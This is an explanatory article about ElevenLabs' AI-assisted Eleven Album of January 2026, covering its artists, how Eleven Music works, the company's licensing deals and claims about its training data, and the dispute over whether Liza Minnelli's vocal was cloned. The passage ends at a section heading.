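# The Eleven Album: ElevenLabs' January 2026 release of AI-assisted songs with Liza Minnelli, Art Garfunkel and others

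## What ElevenLabs released in January 2026

The Eleven Album is a collection of songs that the AI audio company ElevenLabs released on 21 January 2026. ElevenLabs credited thirteen acts, including the singers Liza Minnelli and Art Garfunkel. Each made a track with help from Eleven Music, ElevenLabs' model for generating music from a written description. In its press release, ElevenLabs (2026) presented the album as a demonstration that musicians can use AI and keep full authorship and commercial rights. In *ElevenLabs made an AI album to plug its music generator*, The Verge's Jess Weatherbed wrote that the company was also using the album to market Eleven Music and another service from 2025, the Iconic Marketplace, where companies ask rights holders to license a famous voice or identity. A second album followed in spring 2026, after which the January release became Vol. 1.

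Piotr Dąbkowski and Mati Staniszewski founded ElevenLabs in 2022. The company is based in London and is best known for its synthetic voice software, which reads text aloud and can sound like a real person. It added music later.

ElevenLabs' valuation was rising fast when the album came out, and the latest figure, from September 2025, was $6.6 billion. BitcoinEthereumNews' *ElevenLabs Just Dropped An AI Music Album Featuring Grammy Legends*, a repost of a Forbes article from the day of the release, mentioned that the company could soon be worth as much as $11 billion. About two weeks later, ElevenLabs raised $500 million at that valuation, Publishers Weekly reported. By the end of September 2026, the valuation had doubled to $22 billion in a deal where investors bought $300 million of shares from employees, according to ElevenLabs (2026). ElevenLabs attributed much of its growth to the conversational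 agents it sells to businesses, so the rise doesn't show how well the album did.

To make a song with Eleven Music, a user types a *prompt*, a written description of the music wanted, and the model returns a recording, with or without singing. A musician may keep the whole recording or only the *arrangement*, the song's instrumental accompaniment, rhythm and structure. Emily Falvey, one of the thirteen, had the model generate a backing track in the style of tropical house, a light form of dance music, and wrote her song over it. Users can also download a track as up to six *stems*, separate audio files for parts such as the drums or the vocals, so a producer can rework the drums without changing the vocals.

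A *voice clone* is a model that produces new speech or singing in a particular person's voice. ElevenLabs sells both voice clones and music, so listeners could not tell from the announcement which they were hearing. Consequence's *Liza Minnelli and Art Garfunkel Lend Their Voices to New AI Album* said it was unclear whether the two singers' voices would be human, machine-assisted or fully generated. Minnelli has since insisted that the voice on her track is her own.

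### The thirteen acts

The table mostly follows ElevenLabs' descriptions, and its audience figures also come from ElevenLabs. Two of the acts are *virtual artists*, invented performers whose music and image are made largely with AI.

| Act | Who they are |
|---|---|
| Liza Minnelli | Singer and actor, star of the film *Cabaret*, winner of Emmy, Grammy, Oscar and Tony awards |
| Art Garfunkel | Singer, half of the duo Simon & Garfunkel |
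| Michael Feinstein | Singer and pianist devoted to the Great American Songbook, the popular standards of the early and mid twentieth century |
| Patrick Patrikios | Songwriter and producer who has worked for Britney Spears, Christina Aguilera and the Backstreet Boys |
| King Willonius | Comedian and musician, known for the viral AI song "BBL Drizzy" |
| IAMSU! | Rapper and producer from the San Francisco Bay Area |
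| Demitri Lerios | Composer and producer for film and television |
| Emily Falvey | Singer and songwriter in Nashville |
| Sunsetto | Singer, songwriter and producer from Halifax, Nova Scotia |
| KondZilla | Brazilian producer of funk and urban music, with about 40 billion YouTube views |
| Chris Lyons | Producer and DJ, and a general partner at the venture capital firm a16z |
| Kai | Virtual artist, presented as an anime DJ who plays house music |
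| Angelbaby | Virtual artist mixing grunge, post-punk and alternative pop, with over 400,000 monthly listeners on Spotify |

Two of the names vary across ElevenLabs' pages. The composer is "Leiros" in the press release and the blog post *Introducing The Eleven Album*, but "Lerios" on the album's web page, *Meet the Eleven Album*. The Verge and Consequence also print "Lerios", which is probably right. King Willonius is listed without "King" in the press release but with it on the other two pages.

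Lyons is unusual among the thirteen listed artists because his firm, a16z (Andreessen Horowitz), has a financial stake in ElevenLabs. It has invested in the company since 2023 and helped lead several of its funding rounds. This does not make his track any less his own work. ElevenLabs gave his job in the press release but did not mention the investment, and by June 2026 its album page described him only as a producer, DJ and engineer.

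The KondZilla credit is also ambiguous. In January ElevenLabs quoted KondZilla as one person, a "Brazilian super-producer" speaking about his experiments with the model. The later album page lists, under the same name, a "Partner Director at KondZilla" who leads branded content and AI projects, with a picture labelled "Tico". KondZilla is evidently a business as well as a stage name, and a member of its staff may have made the track.

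### An album, a compilation or a playlist

Reports differ on the number of tracks. McQuarrie (2026), in *Renowned Artists Collaborated on The Eleven Album by ElevenLabs*, counted eight. The Daily Beast's *Music Legend, 79, Ends 13-Year Hiatus With AI Song* gives 11 songs by 11 musicians. The Mercury News, quoted in Briefly's *Liza Minnelli defends use of AI on first new song*, called Minnelli's song one of 13.

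Thirteen is the best-supported count. ElevenLabs named thirteen acts and wrote that each contributor had produced a track, and both Weatherbed and NBC News' *Liza Minnelli is among the artists who collaborated* reported thirteen artists. The lower counts probably came from people counting only the songs on Spotify. Mashable's *An AI Liza Minnelli is the star of the ‘Eleven Album’* (2026) reported that on 22 January many of the songs were streaming there in a public playlist, while others, including Minnelli's, were on the ElevenLabs website. An ElevenLabs spokesperson promised that all of them would reach Spotify soon. The Daily Beast's count of eleven may have arisen in the same way, or from the album's title, or from leaving out the two virtual artists. The album page can't settle the count because by June it listed twenty names, and the seven new ones probably belong to the second album.

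The Eleven Album was a playlist, a list of links to recordings that may have different owners and release dates. A label or distributor normally delivers an album to a streaming service as a single release, with all the tracks under one title. ElevenLabs stated in the press release that the artists kept ownership and put out their tracks "through their own streaming channels", and a playlist is the obvious way to collect songs published like that. The company called the project a "music series" in the opening lines of the press release. eWeek's *Liza Minnelli, Art Garfunkel Join Artists Co-Creating Songs With ElevenLabs AI Tech* (2026) called it a compilation, which fits better than "album".

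Consequence, in an article that draws on Billboard, reported instead that ElevenLabs had signed an exclusive partnership with Spotify to release the album. This cannot be literally true, because ElevenLabs offered the songs on its own website from the first day, and for a time some were available only there. The press release lists Spotify as a place to listen but does not mention a partnership, which ElevenLabs would probably have included, since it named many other partners. The report could still be true in a weaker sense if Spotify was the only streaming service where ElevenLabs collected the songs in one place. The evidence supports a playlist on Spotify, a page on the ElevenLabs site, and separate releases by the artists, but it does not establish whether the two companies had a contract.

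### Two claims in the press release

ElevenLabs cited the artists' past streams to show the project's importance, but its press release contains two different totals. The main text gives the artists' combined total as over 5 billion streams, while a few paragraphs later Staniszewski, the chief executive, gives it as over 1 billion. In its blog post, ElevenLabs wrote only "billions of streams".

The two numbers are technically compatible, because anything over 5 billion is also over 1 billion. But on the album page, ElevenLabs credits Patrikios alone with over 5 billion streams across his releases. If that is correct, readers can't learn anything about the other twelve acts, including Garfunkel and Minnelli, from the combined figure in the press release. Somebody might have applied Patrikios's personal total to the whole group. Patrikios also writes and produces for other performers, and ElevenLabs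 does not explain whether streams of those songs count. Neither total is safe to repeat as fact, because ElevenLabs gives no method or source on any of its pages.

ElevenLabs called the album the first large-scale collaboration between AI and multiple music artists with a "creator-first, rights-secure framework". Staniszewski called it the first large-scale collaboration between artists and AI to bring together talent of this standing. NBC News understood ElevenLabs to be claiming the first major AI-generated album made with full permission from human artists. NBC News, Forbes and BroadwayWorld's *Liza Minnelli Partners with ElevenLabs on New AI Music Project* (2026) all attributed the claim of a first to ElevenLabs without confirming it.

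Two earlier projects have at least a rival claim. In 2018 the French songwriter Benoît Carré, under the name SKYGGE, released *Hello World*, an album on which he and guest musicians, including the Canadian singer Kiesza, made songs with AI composition software. In 2023 YouTube began testing Dream Track, which let a small group of its video creators generate short soundtracks with AI versions of nine artists' voices. The artists, including John Legend and Sia, had agreed to take part. Dream Track is the weaker precedent, since it was a tool for making clips and the artists did not write the music. *Hello World* is much closer because several artists chose to work with AI and the result was an album.

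ElevenLabs' claim can be neither confirmed nor refuted, because its press release does not define "large-scale" or "rights-secure framework". The company could argue that its project was bigger than earlier ones, or that its ownership terms were new. The Eleven Album was an early example of a multi-artist AI release with well-known names, but it was not the first project to bring several willing artists together around AI.

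### AI music in January 2026

The press release stressed rights for a commercial reason. In 2024 the three major record companies (Universal, Sony and Warner) sued Suno and Udio, which also generate songs from prompts, for copyright infringement over the recordings used to train their models. The labels began making deals late in 2025. Universal and Warner settled with Udio and signed licences with it and with another AI company, Stability AI, and all three majors licensed music to Klay, a small Los Angeles firm, according to NBC News. Weatherbed also listed Suno among the companies that had reached agreements with labels. Music AI's *ElevenLabs Taps Liza Minnelli for an AI Album* still described the majors as in a full-blown legal battle with both Suno and Udio, but Universal and Warner had already settled with Udio. Some of the litigation continued, and in September ArtistDirect's *Universal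 Music Group Teams With ElevenLabs to Launch Fan-Focused AI Remix Platform* (2026) reported only that some of the disputes had ended. By then Suno had a model trained on licensed songs from Warner and from BMG, another music company. AI music was still far from generally accepted, and the online music store Bandcamp banned it in the same month that The Eleven Album came out, as eWeek noted.

ElevenLabs had agreements with Kobalt, which represents songwriters, and with Merlin, which represents independent labels. It had no licence from any of the three major labels until September 2026, when ElevenLabs (2026) announced an agreement with Universal.

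## How Eleven Music makes a track and what it learned from

ElevenLabs' user guide *Music*, as it stood in November 2025, is the best record of the version of Eleven Music that the album's artists had. ElevenLabs has replaced the model twice since then, so its current pages describe features that those artists probably did not have.

### From a prompt to a finished file

Suppose a songwriter wants a tropical house backing to sing over, as Emily Falvey did. Tropical house is slower and softer than most dance music, with a steady kick drum and bright plucked melodies that often sound like a marimba. The songwriter might type "warm tropical house instrumental, 100 beats per minute, marimba-style plucks, soft kick drum, no vocals" (an invented example, not from Falvey's session). ElevenLabs advises users to write in about this much detail and to name the genre, instruments, mood, tempo and purpose.

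The songwriter then chooses a length and a number of variants, or different attempts at the same prompt. In November 2025 a song could last from 10 seconds to 5 minutes, or the songwriter could have the model set the length automatically. For the most control, ElevenLabs suggested generating about 30 seconds first and then adding one section at a time.

Developers who reach the model through their own software can replace the prompt with a *composition plan*, a structured list of the song's sections. ElevenLabs' *Composition plans* describes the format for the first version of the model. A plan sets styles for the whole song, then gives each section its own name, length, lyrics, and styles to include or avoid. Developers can also have the software draft a plan from a prompt, then correct it before generating any sound. The website's editor gives musicians much the same control without code,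 showing each section as a block in a row.

For the tropical house track, the styles for the whole song would include "tropical house" and "100 BPM", and "vocals" would go on the list of things to avoid. The lyrics stay empty because the songwriter will sing. The sections might look like this:

| Section | Bars | Length | Include | Avoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intro | 8 | 19.2 s | marimba plucks, soft synth chords | drums |
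| Verse | 16 | 38.4 s | light kick drum, warm bass, sparse melody | busy lead melody |
| Build | 8 | 19.2 s | rising synth, quickening claps | sudden silence |
| Chorus | 16 | 38.4 s | full drums, bright plucked melody | quiet |
| Outro | 8 | 19.2 s | fading drums, repeating plucks | abrupt ending |

The verse has a sparse melody so that the synth does not compete with the singer. At 100 beats per minute, a four-beat bar lasts 2.4 seconds, and the backing lasts 2 minutes 14 seconds. Every section is a whole number of bars because the model follows the lengths strictly by default, and with a 40-second verse, the chorus could start in the middle of a bar. Users can turn strict timing off, which ElevenLabs recommends for better sound quality, and the model then adjusts the lengths to make the transitions smoother.

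The model returns a single mixed recording at 44,100 samples per second (44.1 kHz), the same rate as a CD. In November 2025, the website exported it only as an MP3 at 128 to 192 kilobits per second. Uncompressed CD audio takes about 1,411 kilobits per second, so the MP3 leaves out detail that a mixing engineer might want. ElevenLabs' current documentation page, *Eleven Music*, also lists WAV, which normally preserves that detail.

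If the chorus is too heavy, the songwriter can change that section's styles or type an instruction such as "make the drums lighter in the chorus". The sound does not change until they press Generate. According to the November guide, the model then made a new version of the song. ElevenLabs later announced in a blog post, *Eleven Music*, that users could regenerate one section without re-rendering the full track. Engineers call this *inpainting*, a term from picture restoration, because the model fills a gap with new material that fits the music on either side.

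The same post introduced a way to split a song into stems. The two-stem option separates the vocals from the instruments. The four-stem option gives vocals, drums, bass and everything else, so in this example the marimba plucks and synth chords would end up in one file. A six-stem option divides the song more finely. Aprovan Labs' *Stem Separation*, a copy of ElevenLabs' technical reference, describes a tool that separates an existing audio file. The stems are therefore estimates that software makes from the finished mix, rather than separate recordings like those a band makes in a studio, and a little of the kick drum may remain in the bass file. Splitting a song into two stems adds half the price of generating it, and splitting it into four adds the full price again.

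The songwriter can then record a vocal over the AI backing track in ordinary recording software. Consequence, citing Billboard, reported that some of the album's songwriters did this, while other songs were entirely AI-generated.

### How text-to-music models generally work

ElevenLabs has published very little about how Eleven Music turns a prompt into a recording. Its documentation describes Eleven Music as a text-to-music model and lists its features, but does not state what type of neural network it uses, how large it is or how many hours of music it was trained on. The general explanation below draws on systems that other companies have described in research papers, and Eleven Music may work differently.

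Sound is hard to generate directly because even a short recording contains so many measurements. A three-minute song at 44.1 kHz has nearly 8 million for each of its two stereo channels. Most systems therefore start by compressing the sound. A neural network called an *encoder* turns each short slice into a few numbers, and a matching *decoder* learns to rebuild the sound from them. MusicGen, which researchers at Meta published in 2023, cuts each second into 50 slices and describes each slice with four codes from lists of 2,048. That makes 200 codes per second instead of the 32,000 measurements in the audio it works with.

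A second network learns to produce the codes from text. Its training material consists of recordings with written descriptions. In MusicGen's approach, the network guesses the next codes from the description and from all the codes so far, and each wrong guess leads to a small adjustment of its internal settings. If *d* is the description and *c*₁ to *c*ₙ are the codes of a song, the model gives the whole song this probability:

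P(*c*₁, …, *c*ₙ | *d*) = P(*c*₁ | *d*) × P(*c*₂ | *c*₁, *d*) × … × P(*c*ₙ | *c*₁, …, *c*ₙ₋₁, *d*)

To generate a new song, the model picks codes step by step according to these probabilities, and the decoder turns them into sound. Because the choice is partly random, the same prompt can produce several variants. Stability AI's Stable Audio uses another method, *diffusion*. It starts with random noise in the compressed form and removes a little at each step until the result fits the description.

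With either method, a system can replace a chorus by keeping the codes for the verse and outro fixed and generating only the codes between them. It can avoid a style by computing what it would produce from a description of that style and moving the result away from that. ElevenLabs' inpainting and its lists of styles to avoid may use these techniques, but the company has not explained how they work.

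### The version that the album's artists used

ElevenLabs launched Eleven Music on 5 August 2025 and announced it in a press release that day (ElevenLabs, 2025). Music Business Worldwide reported the launch at the time in *Eleven Music, new AI rival to Suno, launches with Kobalt, Merlin deals*. ElevenLabs' later press release for the album still called the model "newly unveiled", and Mashable put the launch in December 2025. Mashable may have been thinking of the stem separation tool, which ElevenLabs publicised on 22 December, according to Blockchain News' *AI Stem Separation Technology by ElevenLabs Enables Advanced Song Splitting* (2025).

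The album's artists therefore worked with the first version, which ElevenLabs now calls v1. Version 2 came out in late May 2026, nearly ten months after Eleven Music launched, as TechCrunch reported in *ElevenLabs’s new music generation model can switch genres mid-track* (2026). Version 2 can move from opera to heavy metal within one song, sustain fast rap and place sound effects inside a track. The guide to v1 already explained how to build a song in sections, though ElevenLabs' *Introducing Music v2* presented section-by-section composition as an advance over generating short clips.

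Version 2.5, which sounds better and follows prompts more closely, was available by the end of September 2026, when Scenario's *ElevenLabs Models* (2026) listed it. Version 2 is now the default on the website. ElevenLabs will remove version 1, which was used for the album, on 31 January 2027.

Users of the newer versions can upload about 30 seconds of audio to guide the style of a track. They can also *fine-tune* the model by training it further on their own music. This takes five to ten minutes, and ElevenLabs screens the uploads for other people's copyrighted music. The November 2025 guide mentions neither feature, so an artist using the public version of v1 could guide it only with words. ElevenLabs may have given the album's artists extra tools or help from its staff.

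The company's pages also differ on track length and file formats. The documentation page gives a maximum of 5 minutes and lists WAV files as available. The current edition of the user guide, also called *Music*, gives 10 minutes and still lists formats other than MP3 as coming "soon".

### The Kobalt and Merlin licences

ElevenLabs announced its agreements with Kobalt and Merlin on the day it launched Eleven Music, but they were for a different model, Eleven Music Pro. According to the launch press release, Kobalt's and Merlin's artists and songwriters would take part in developing Pro, which the company planned to release "in the coming months". A source told Billboard that Pro would learn from the songs of those who agreed to participate.

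ElevenLabs needed both partners because a recorded song carries two copyrights. Kobalt, a publisher, handles the copyright in the composition (the words and music) for its songwriters, while Merlin's member labels and distributors control the copyright in the recording. Those members hold about 15% of the recorded music market, according to Merlin.

Kobalt's songwriters have to opt in before their songs can be used for training, and all of Merlin's deals are optional for its members. Kobalt's chief executive, Laurent Hubert, explained two further requirements in a note to clients, quoted in Music Business Worldwide's *Kobalt’s AI deal with Suno rival ElevenLabs guarantees publishing ‘parity’*. Kobalt must control all of a song's *mechanical rights*, the rights to reproduce the composition, and Merlin must have cleared the matching recording. This excludes a hit with three writers at three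 publishers, as well as a Kobalt song recorded by a major label's artist. Many well-known songs are excluded for one of these reasons, so the pool was probably much smaller than Kobalt's catalogue of over a million songs. Hubert's note left open the possibility that the pool would grow if other record companies signed with ElevenLabs.

The publishing and recording sides split the royalties about equally. That is unusually good for songwriters, since the publishing side typically gets only about 25% in streaming. Kobalt also secured a *most favoured nation* clause, which automatically improves its terms to match if a record company negotiates better ones. Music Business Worldwide pointed out that the clause could put off large record companies that want more than half.

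Kobalt's participants then share a royalty pool according to how many of their works the model learned from, with extra weight for songs that are popular on other digital platforms. If the pool were $100,000 for 1,000 songs, for example, a writer with ten songs of average weight would receive $1,000, and one whose ten songs carried twice the average weight would receive $2,000. Billboard's source would not say how Kobalt measures popularity, so writers cannot work out their shares from what is public. The formula also does not count how many of the tracks users generate resemble a writer's songs.

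Kobalt's licence is worldwide and lasts two years. If it began when the companies announced it, it will end in August 2027. Neither Billboard nor Music Business Worldwide reported what would then happen to a model trained on the songs. A developer cannot simply delete a song from a trained model, and the reliable way to remove its influence is to train the model again without it. Less is known about Merlin's licence, though Billboard's source described its payments and safeguards as similar to Kobalt's.

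Kobalt told its clients that the model's output would contain no lyrics or song titles from existing works, no names of artists, writers or companies, and no identifiable soundalikes. ElevenLabs would monitor use of the music with watermarks and *fingerprinting*, which recognises a recording by its sound. An outside company acceptable to both sides would detect and block copyrighted material in the output. ElevenLabs' terms also forbid users to enter an artist's name, a song or album title, or a recognisable stretch of someone's lyrics in a prompt. If a developer puts copyrighted material into a plan's styles, the software rejects the plan and suggests an alternative. Anyone with access can test these restrictions, but the monitoring and blocking are harder for an outsider to observe.

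Kobalt also described modest uses for the project in an email to its songwriters, calling it a "production music library" and giving background music for brands and novelty songs as examples. Five months later, ElevenLabs was using the same product line to promote new songs by Liza Minnelli and Art Garfunkel.

Eleven Music Pro does not appear in ElevenLabs' current documentation, which lists only v1, v2 and v2.5. Pro may have been renamed v2 and trained on the Kobalt and Merlin songs, but the v2 announcement mentions neither company and cites a more recent licensing agreement with the music company Believe. Reports from August 2025 suggest that the Kobalt and Merlin songs did not help train the model behind The Eleven Album, although ElevenLabs' blog post about the album could easily give the impression that they did. The post says the Kobalt and Merlin partnerships let artists and songwriters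 help shape AI music models.

### The claim of licensed training data

The first model seems to have learned from production music, which composers write for films, advertising and other media. Music Business Worldwide reported this as its understanding, without naming a source. It fits the other deals ElevenLabs had made by then. Billboard named two: one with Landr, which distributes independent artists' music, and one with SourceAudio, which licenses music for film and television.

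SourceAudio (2025) advertised a catalogue of over 14 million tracks for AI training. It shows rights holders the price and purpose of each deal, and they decide whether to join. The number that joined ElevenLabs' deal is not public, but even a small fraction of the catalogue could have been enough to build a working model on licensed music alone. Meta's researchers trained MusicGen on about 20,000 hours of licensed music, which is about 3% of the roughly 700,000 hours in SourceAudio's full catalogue, assuming three minutes a track.

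When the album came out, Sophia Noel of ElevenLabs' partnerships team told NBC News that the model was "fully trained on licensed music" and that the company had not stolen any. Justine Bateman, a filmmaker and prominent critic of generative AI, argued in a Mashable interview about the album that AI consists "99.9 percent of the time" of "completely stolen work".

The two statements conflict less than they seem to, because Bateman was talking about AI in general. She gave no evidence about Eleven Music, and her percentage was a figure of speech. Her charge is stronger against companies that trained on recordings without permission, as the major labels accused Suno and Udio of doing. ElevenLabs' known deals make Noel's account plausible, and the chief executives of Kobalt and Merlin vouched for the company's approach. But they were business partners who stood to earn royalties, and neither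 described the first model's training data.

Even if Noel is right, "licensed" does not mean that every musician agreed. Depending on the performers' contracts, a library or label that owns a recording can often license it without asking the session players or singers on it. A complete set of licences would not satisfy someone who objects to that.

ElevenLabs has also varied its wording. In a 2026 report, Music Business Worldwide quoted the company describing Eleven Music as "trained on licensed music", without Noel's "fully". In the current version of its v2 announcement, ElevenLabs says it built the model "in partnership with artists, labels, and publishers". This is a weaker claim, since a company can have partners and still use other data. AI Musicpreneur made a stronger claim in its report on v2, calling the model "trained only on licensed data".

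Outsiders can confirm that the deals exist but can't see the training files. They can look for indirect evidence by generating many tracks and comparing them with known recordings, because models sometimes memorise and reproduce parts of their training data. A close copy of an unlicensed song would be strong evidence that ElevenLabs trained on unlicensed music. Finding no copies would prove little, since models reproduce only a small part of their training data and filters that block copyrighted output would hide any copies. Testers can run this comparison on v1 until the end of January 2027.

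Disclosure laws help only a little. California requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. Suno's *CA AB 2013 Disclosure*, written to meet that law, lists its users' content and "certain other licensed content" among its sources, so a songwriter can't use it to find out whether a particular song was included. ElevenLabs' documentation for Eleven Music contains no comparable summary. The European Union also requires a public summary, using a template explained in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content*. That requirement applies to general-purpose AI models and may not cover a model that only makes music.

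*Generative AI Training and Copyright Law* (Dornis and Stober, 2025) treats documenting training data in enough detail as a challenge in itself. For Eleven Music, an independent auditor would have to compare the list of training files with the licences, song by song and for both copyrights. ElevenLabs mentions no such audit in its launch press release or its v2 announcement.

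## Liza Minnelli's dance track and the dispute over her voice

"Kids Wait Till You Hear This" is a deep-house track, a smooth, steady kind of electronic dance music, and Minnelli does not sing on it. The Independent's *Liza Minnelli clarifies how much AI was used in her new song* describes an AI-created arrangement with spoken lines and shout-outs from Minnelli. The dispute over her voice was about little more than these few phrases. According to eWeek, she repeats the title and "All eyes on you", then ends with "All eyes on me".

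### A single and a memoir

Minnelli was 79 and had released her last full album, *Confessions*, in 2010. She had not released new music since 2013, when she recorded "A Love Letter from the Times" for *Smash*, an NBC drama about the making of a Broadway musical. Coleman's *Liza Minnelli defends AI use on first new song in 13 years* (Entertainment Weekly, 2026) mentions one small exception, an introduction Minnelli recorded for the singer Nicolas King's 2021 album *Act One*.

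Minnelli had made dance music before. In 1989 she recorded the album *Results* with the Pet Shop Boys, a British electronic duo, and their version of Stephen Sondheim's "Losing My Mind" reached the top ten in Britain. She sang on that album, and people rather than AI made the arrangements. Minnelli called the new song her first EDM (electronic dance music) single since the Pet Shop Boys era. She began her Facebook post about it by announcing that she was "losing my mind", probably a nod to the earlier hit.

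In the same post she called the song "a tease for my book". Her memoir, *Kids, Wait Till You Hear This!*, shares the song's title but adds a comma and an exclamation mark. Grand Central Publishing announced the book in August 2024 in *Legendary Icon of Music, Stage and Screen Liza Minnelli Memoir Acquired* (2024). Hall reported in *Read the Reviews For Liza Minnelli's Memoir* (2026) that it went on sale on 10 March 2026, which was two days before Minnelli turned 80. The song came out almost seven weeks before the book, while shops were taking advance orders.

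Michael Feinstein, who has his own track on The Eleven Album, played a large part in Minnelli's memoir. Publishers Weekly's *Kids, Wait till You Hear This! My Memoir* credits the book to Minnelli, "as told to Michael Feinstein". Carnegie Hall's *Michael Feinstein bio* (2025) calls him its co-creator and traces it to two decades of recorded conversations. Two journalists, Heidi Evans and Josh Getlin, also contributed. Minnelli narrates the audiobook, *Kids, Wait Till You Hear This!* ElevenLabs' press release for the album does not connect Feinstein with Minnelli's song, though his long friendship with Minnelli may help explain why both took part.

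### The suspicion of a cloned voice

ElevenLabs released the song on 21 January 2026. Some listeners took it for a deepfake or voice clone, according to DNA Magazine's *The Internet Asked If Liza Minnelli’s New EDM Track Was A Deepfake*.

They had some reason to, because Consequence, citing Billboard, reported that parts of the album used machine-generated soundalikes of famous people who had agreed to participate. It did not name the songs, but Minnelli and Garfunkel were the most famous people on the album. The press release was also unclear. It quoted Minnelli on "using my voice and new tools in service of expression", which could describe a recording or a clone. BroadwayWorld reported on the day of the release that her vocals were authentic and only the arrangement was generated, but anyone who read only the press release would have missed this.

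Minnelli replied on Facebook. She praised ElevenLabs as a "techno behemoth" that does amazing things, but wrote that she would not allow it to "create, clone or copy" her voice. She said of the song, "we used AI arrangements. Not AI vocals." She added that the shout-outs were all hers and that a few trolls had not bothered to read the truth or check with her or her partners.

The Independent dates this post to Thursday, 22 January, but Coleman and DNA Magazine date it to Wednesday, 21 January. The earlier date is almost certainly right, because Minnelli wrote in the post that the single had come out "today", which also means she was answering critics on the day of its release. Time zones may explain the discrepancy, since a post made after 7 p.m. in New York would carry the next day's date in London, where The Independent is based.

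Her answer did not clear up all the confusion. Mashable's 22 January article had a headline about "An AI Liza Minnelli". Effingham Radio described the album as a showcase for synthetic vocals styled after well-known performers, including Minnelli. DNA Magazine accepted her account but told readers she was singing.

The main evidence that the voice is Minnelli's is her own word and that of her representative, which eWeek reported. Both had an interest in the answer, but their claim is easy to believe because a clone would have saved almost no work. A few spoken phrases take minutes to record, and a producer can repeat a good take as often as the song needs.

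ElevenLabs could probably test the claim. The company's Sophia Noel told NBC News that each cloned voice carries a "sonic fingerprint", a sound frequency that works like a watermark and identifies the voice as ElevenLabs' work. Finding that mark in Minnelli's vocal would show that her denial was wrong. Finding no mark would count in her favour but would not rule out a clone made with another company's software.

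Even if the voice is hers, other people may have made the rest of the track. Mashable wrote that Minnelli's role in the production was unclear and that she had largely withdrawn from public life in recent years while dealing with health problems. She still appeared on *RuPaul's Drag Race* in April 2025 and narrated her audiobook. But she could have recorded her lines for the track in one short session without ever using Eleven Music. She wrote that "we" used AI arrangements, but she did not name her partners or explain who chose the style, wrote the prompts or picked the final version.

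By 29 January she had written about the backlash again. BroadwayWorld's *Liza Minnelli Responds to Backlash Over AI Use in New Song* (2026) quotes her as saying that mean comments about her posts, book and music hurt her, and that unkind people had always used her choices, and the people she loves and trusts, against her. "You either support or troll," she wrote, objecting to people who did both "under the guise of caring about me". Some of these critics may have suspected that others were making her decisions. The quoted passages defend her choices but do not describe how she or anyone else made the song, so Mashable's question remains unanswered.

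### Her listing on the Iconic Marketplace

Minnelli's refusal to let ElevenLabs clone her voice is hard to reconcile with an earlier announcement. When the company opened its Iconic Marketplace in November 2025, it named her among more than 25 voices "available on the platform today". The A.V. Club's *Michael Caine and Liza Minnelli give AI company greenlight* reported that both actors had agreed to let ElevenLabs clone their voices. Of the 28 people listed, only Caine, Minnelli, Garfunkel and the Olympic triple jump champion Al Joyner were alive.

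Her post may have been about this song only, since she was answering people who thought the vocal was fake, and her next sentence begins "On this dance track". But she worded her refusal more broadly, as what she "will not allow" the company to do, which covers the future as well as a song that was already out.

She may also have meant that ElevenLabs could not clone her voice without her approval. Rights holders on the marketplace must approve each commercial use in advance, according to The Decoder's *ElevenLabs opens a marketplace for iconic AI voices*, and TheWrap's *Matthew McConaughey, Michael Caine Partner With ElevenLabs to Produce AI Replicas* also reported that users get no blanket access. According to The A.V. Club, a company requests a voice, ElevenLabs contacts the rights holder, and ElevenLabs replicates the voice only after they agree on a licence. If that is right, Minnelli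 could be listed before any clone of her voice existed, and she could turn down every request.

However, CTech, an Israeli technology news site, reported that ElevenLabs had introduced a voice model of Minnelli along with Caine's, which suggests that a clone of her voice already existed in November. CTech may have assumed that every listed voice had a finished model. ElevenLabs' word, "available", could mean either that a clone was ready or that customers could ask for one.

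If a clone existed, or if Minnelli had agreed to one, her post contradicts that arrangement. She could have changed her mind between November and January, or her representatives could have agreed to the listing without her paying much attention to the details. The A.V. Club's report is weak evidence of what she agreed to, because it quotes Caine but not her and seems to infer her consent from the listing. The marketplace also licenses likenesses and musical styles, so a performer could join without offering a voice, but that probably does not apply to Minnelli, since ElevenLabs listed her as a voice.

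The most likely explanation is that Minnelli was angry about a particular accusation and made a broader statement than her agreement with ElevenLabs justified, while keeping the right to refuse any request for her voice. Taken literally, her words still conflict with the listing, because someone who will never allow a clone has little reason to invite requests for one. None of this makes the vocal on the song more likely to be synthetic, since a performer can license her voice for advertisements and still record her own lines for a single.

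The listing seems to have stayed up at least briefly after the post, since The Independent described Minnelli as part of the marketplace in its article about her denial. Whether she is still listed is less certain. ElevenLabs' November 2025 announcement still named her in June 2026, but companies often leave old announcements unchanged, so this does not show that customers could still request her voice.

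### Judy Garland's voice and her parents' work

Minnelli had already endorsed ElevenLabs' AI version of the voice of her mother, Judy Garland. In the summer of 2024 the company licensed the voices of Garland, James Dean, Burt Reynolds and Laurence Olivier for its Reader App, which reads articles, PDFs and e-books aloud. NBC News misdated these deals to December 2025 in its report on the album. In a statement for the Garland estate, quoted in Playbill's *Your Next Audio Book Might Be Read by Judy Garland*, Minnelli called it exciting to have her mother's voice "available to the countless millions of people who love her", and said the family believed it would bring "new fans to Mama".

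The licence let ElevenLabs use the four stars' voices only for purposes agreed in advance, according to *AI Firm ElevenLabs Sets Audio Reader Pact With Judy Garland, James Dean* (2024), posted by CMG Worldwide, the agency that represents the stars' rights. Users could listen to Garland read but were not supposed to make recordings to share, and ElevenLabs would keep her voice out of the general collection that customers use to create new works. Playbill noted that the app also would not let her voice read swear words aloud.

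By November 2025 Garland's voice was also on the Iconic Marketplace, where companies could ask to use it in commercials. The 2024 terms, as CMG described them, would not have covered commercials, so the estate presumably agreed to broader terms. It is not known whether Minnelli took part in that decision.

Her support for the 2024 licence shows that she did not object to voice cloning in general, and it fits the idea that her post was about controlling her own voice. But she could also have consistently allowed a clone of her mother and refused one of herself, because she can still record new songs herself and Garland died in 1969.

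Minnelli gave ownership as her reason for joining the album. In a statement that ElevenLabs published with the release, she recalled watching her parents "create wonderful dreams that were owned by other people", and added that ElevenLabs let anyone be "a creator and owner". Her father was the film director Vincente Minnelli. He and Garland made many of their best-known films, including *Meet Me in St. Louis* (1944), under contract to MGM, which owned the films.

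The parallel is only partial. The studio owned her parents' films because it financed them and employed the people who made them. A singer in 2026 can own her recordings, with or without AI, by paying for them and releasing them herself. Eleven Music mainly lowers the cost, since a performer with a few spoken lines can get a full dance arrangement without hiring musicians and a producer or sharing the rights with them. The lower cost does not settle how much of a machine-made arrangement she can legally own.

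## How the other twelve acts used the model

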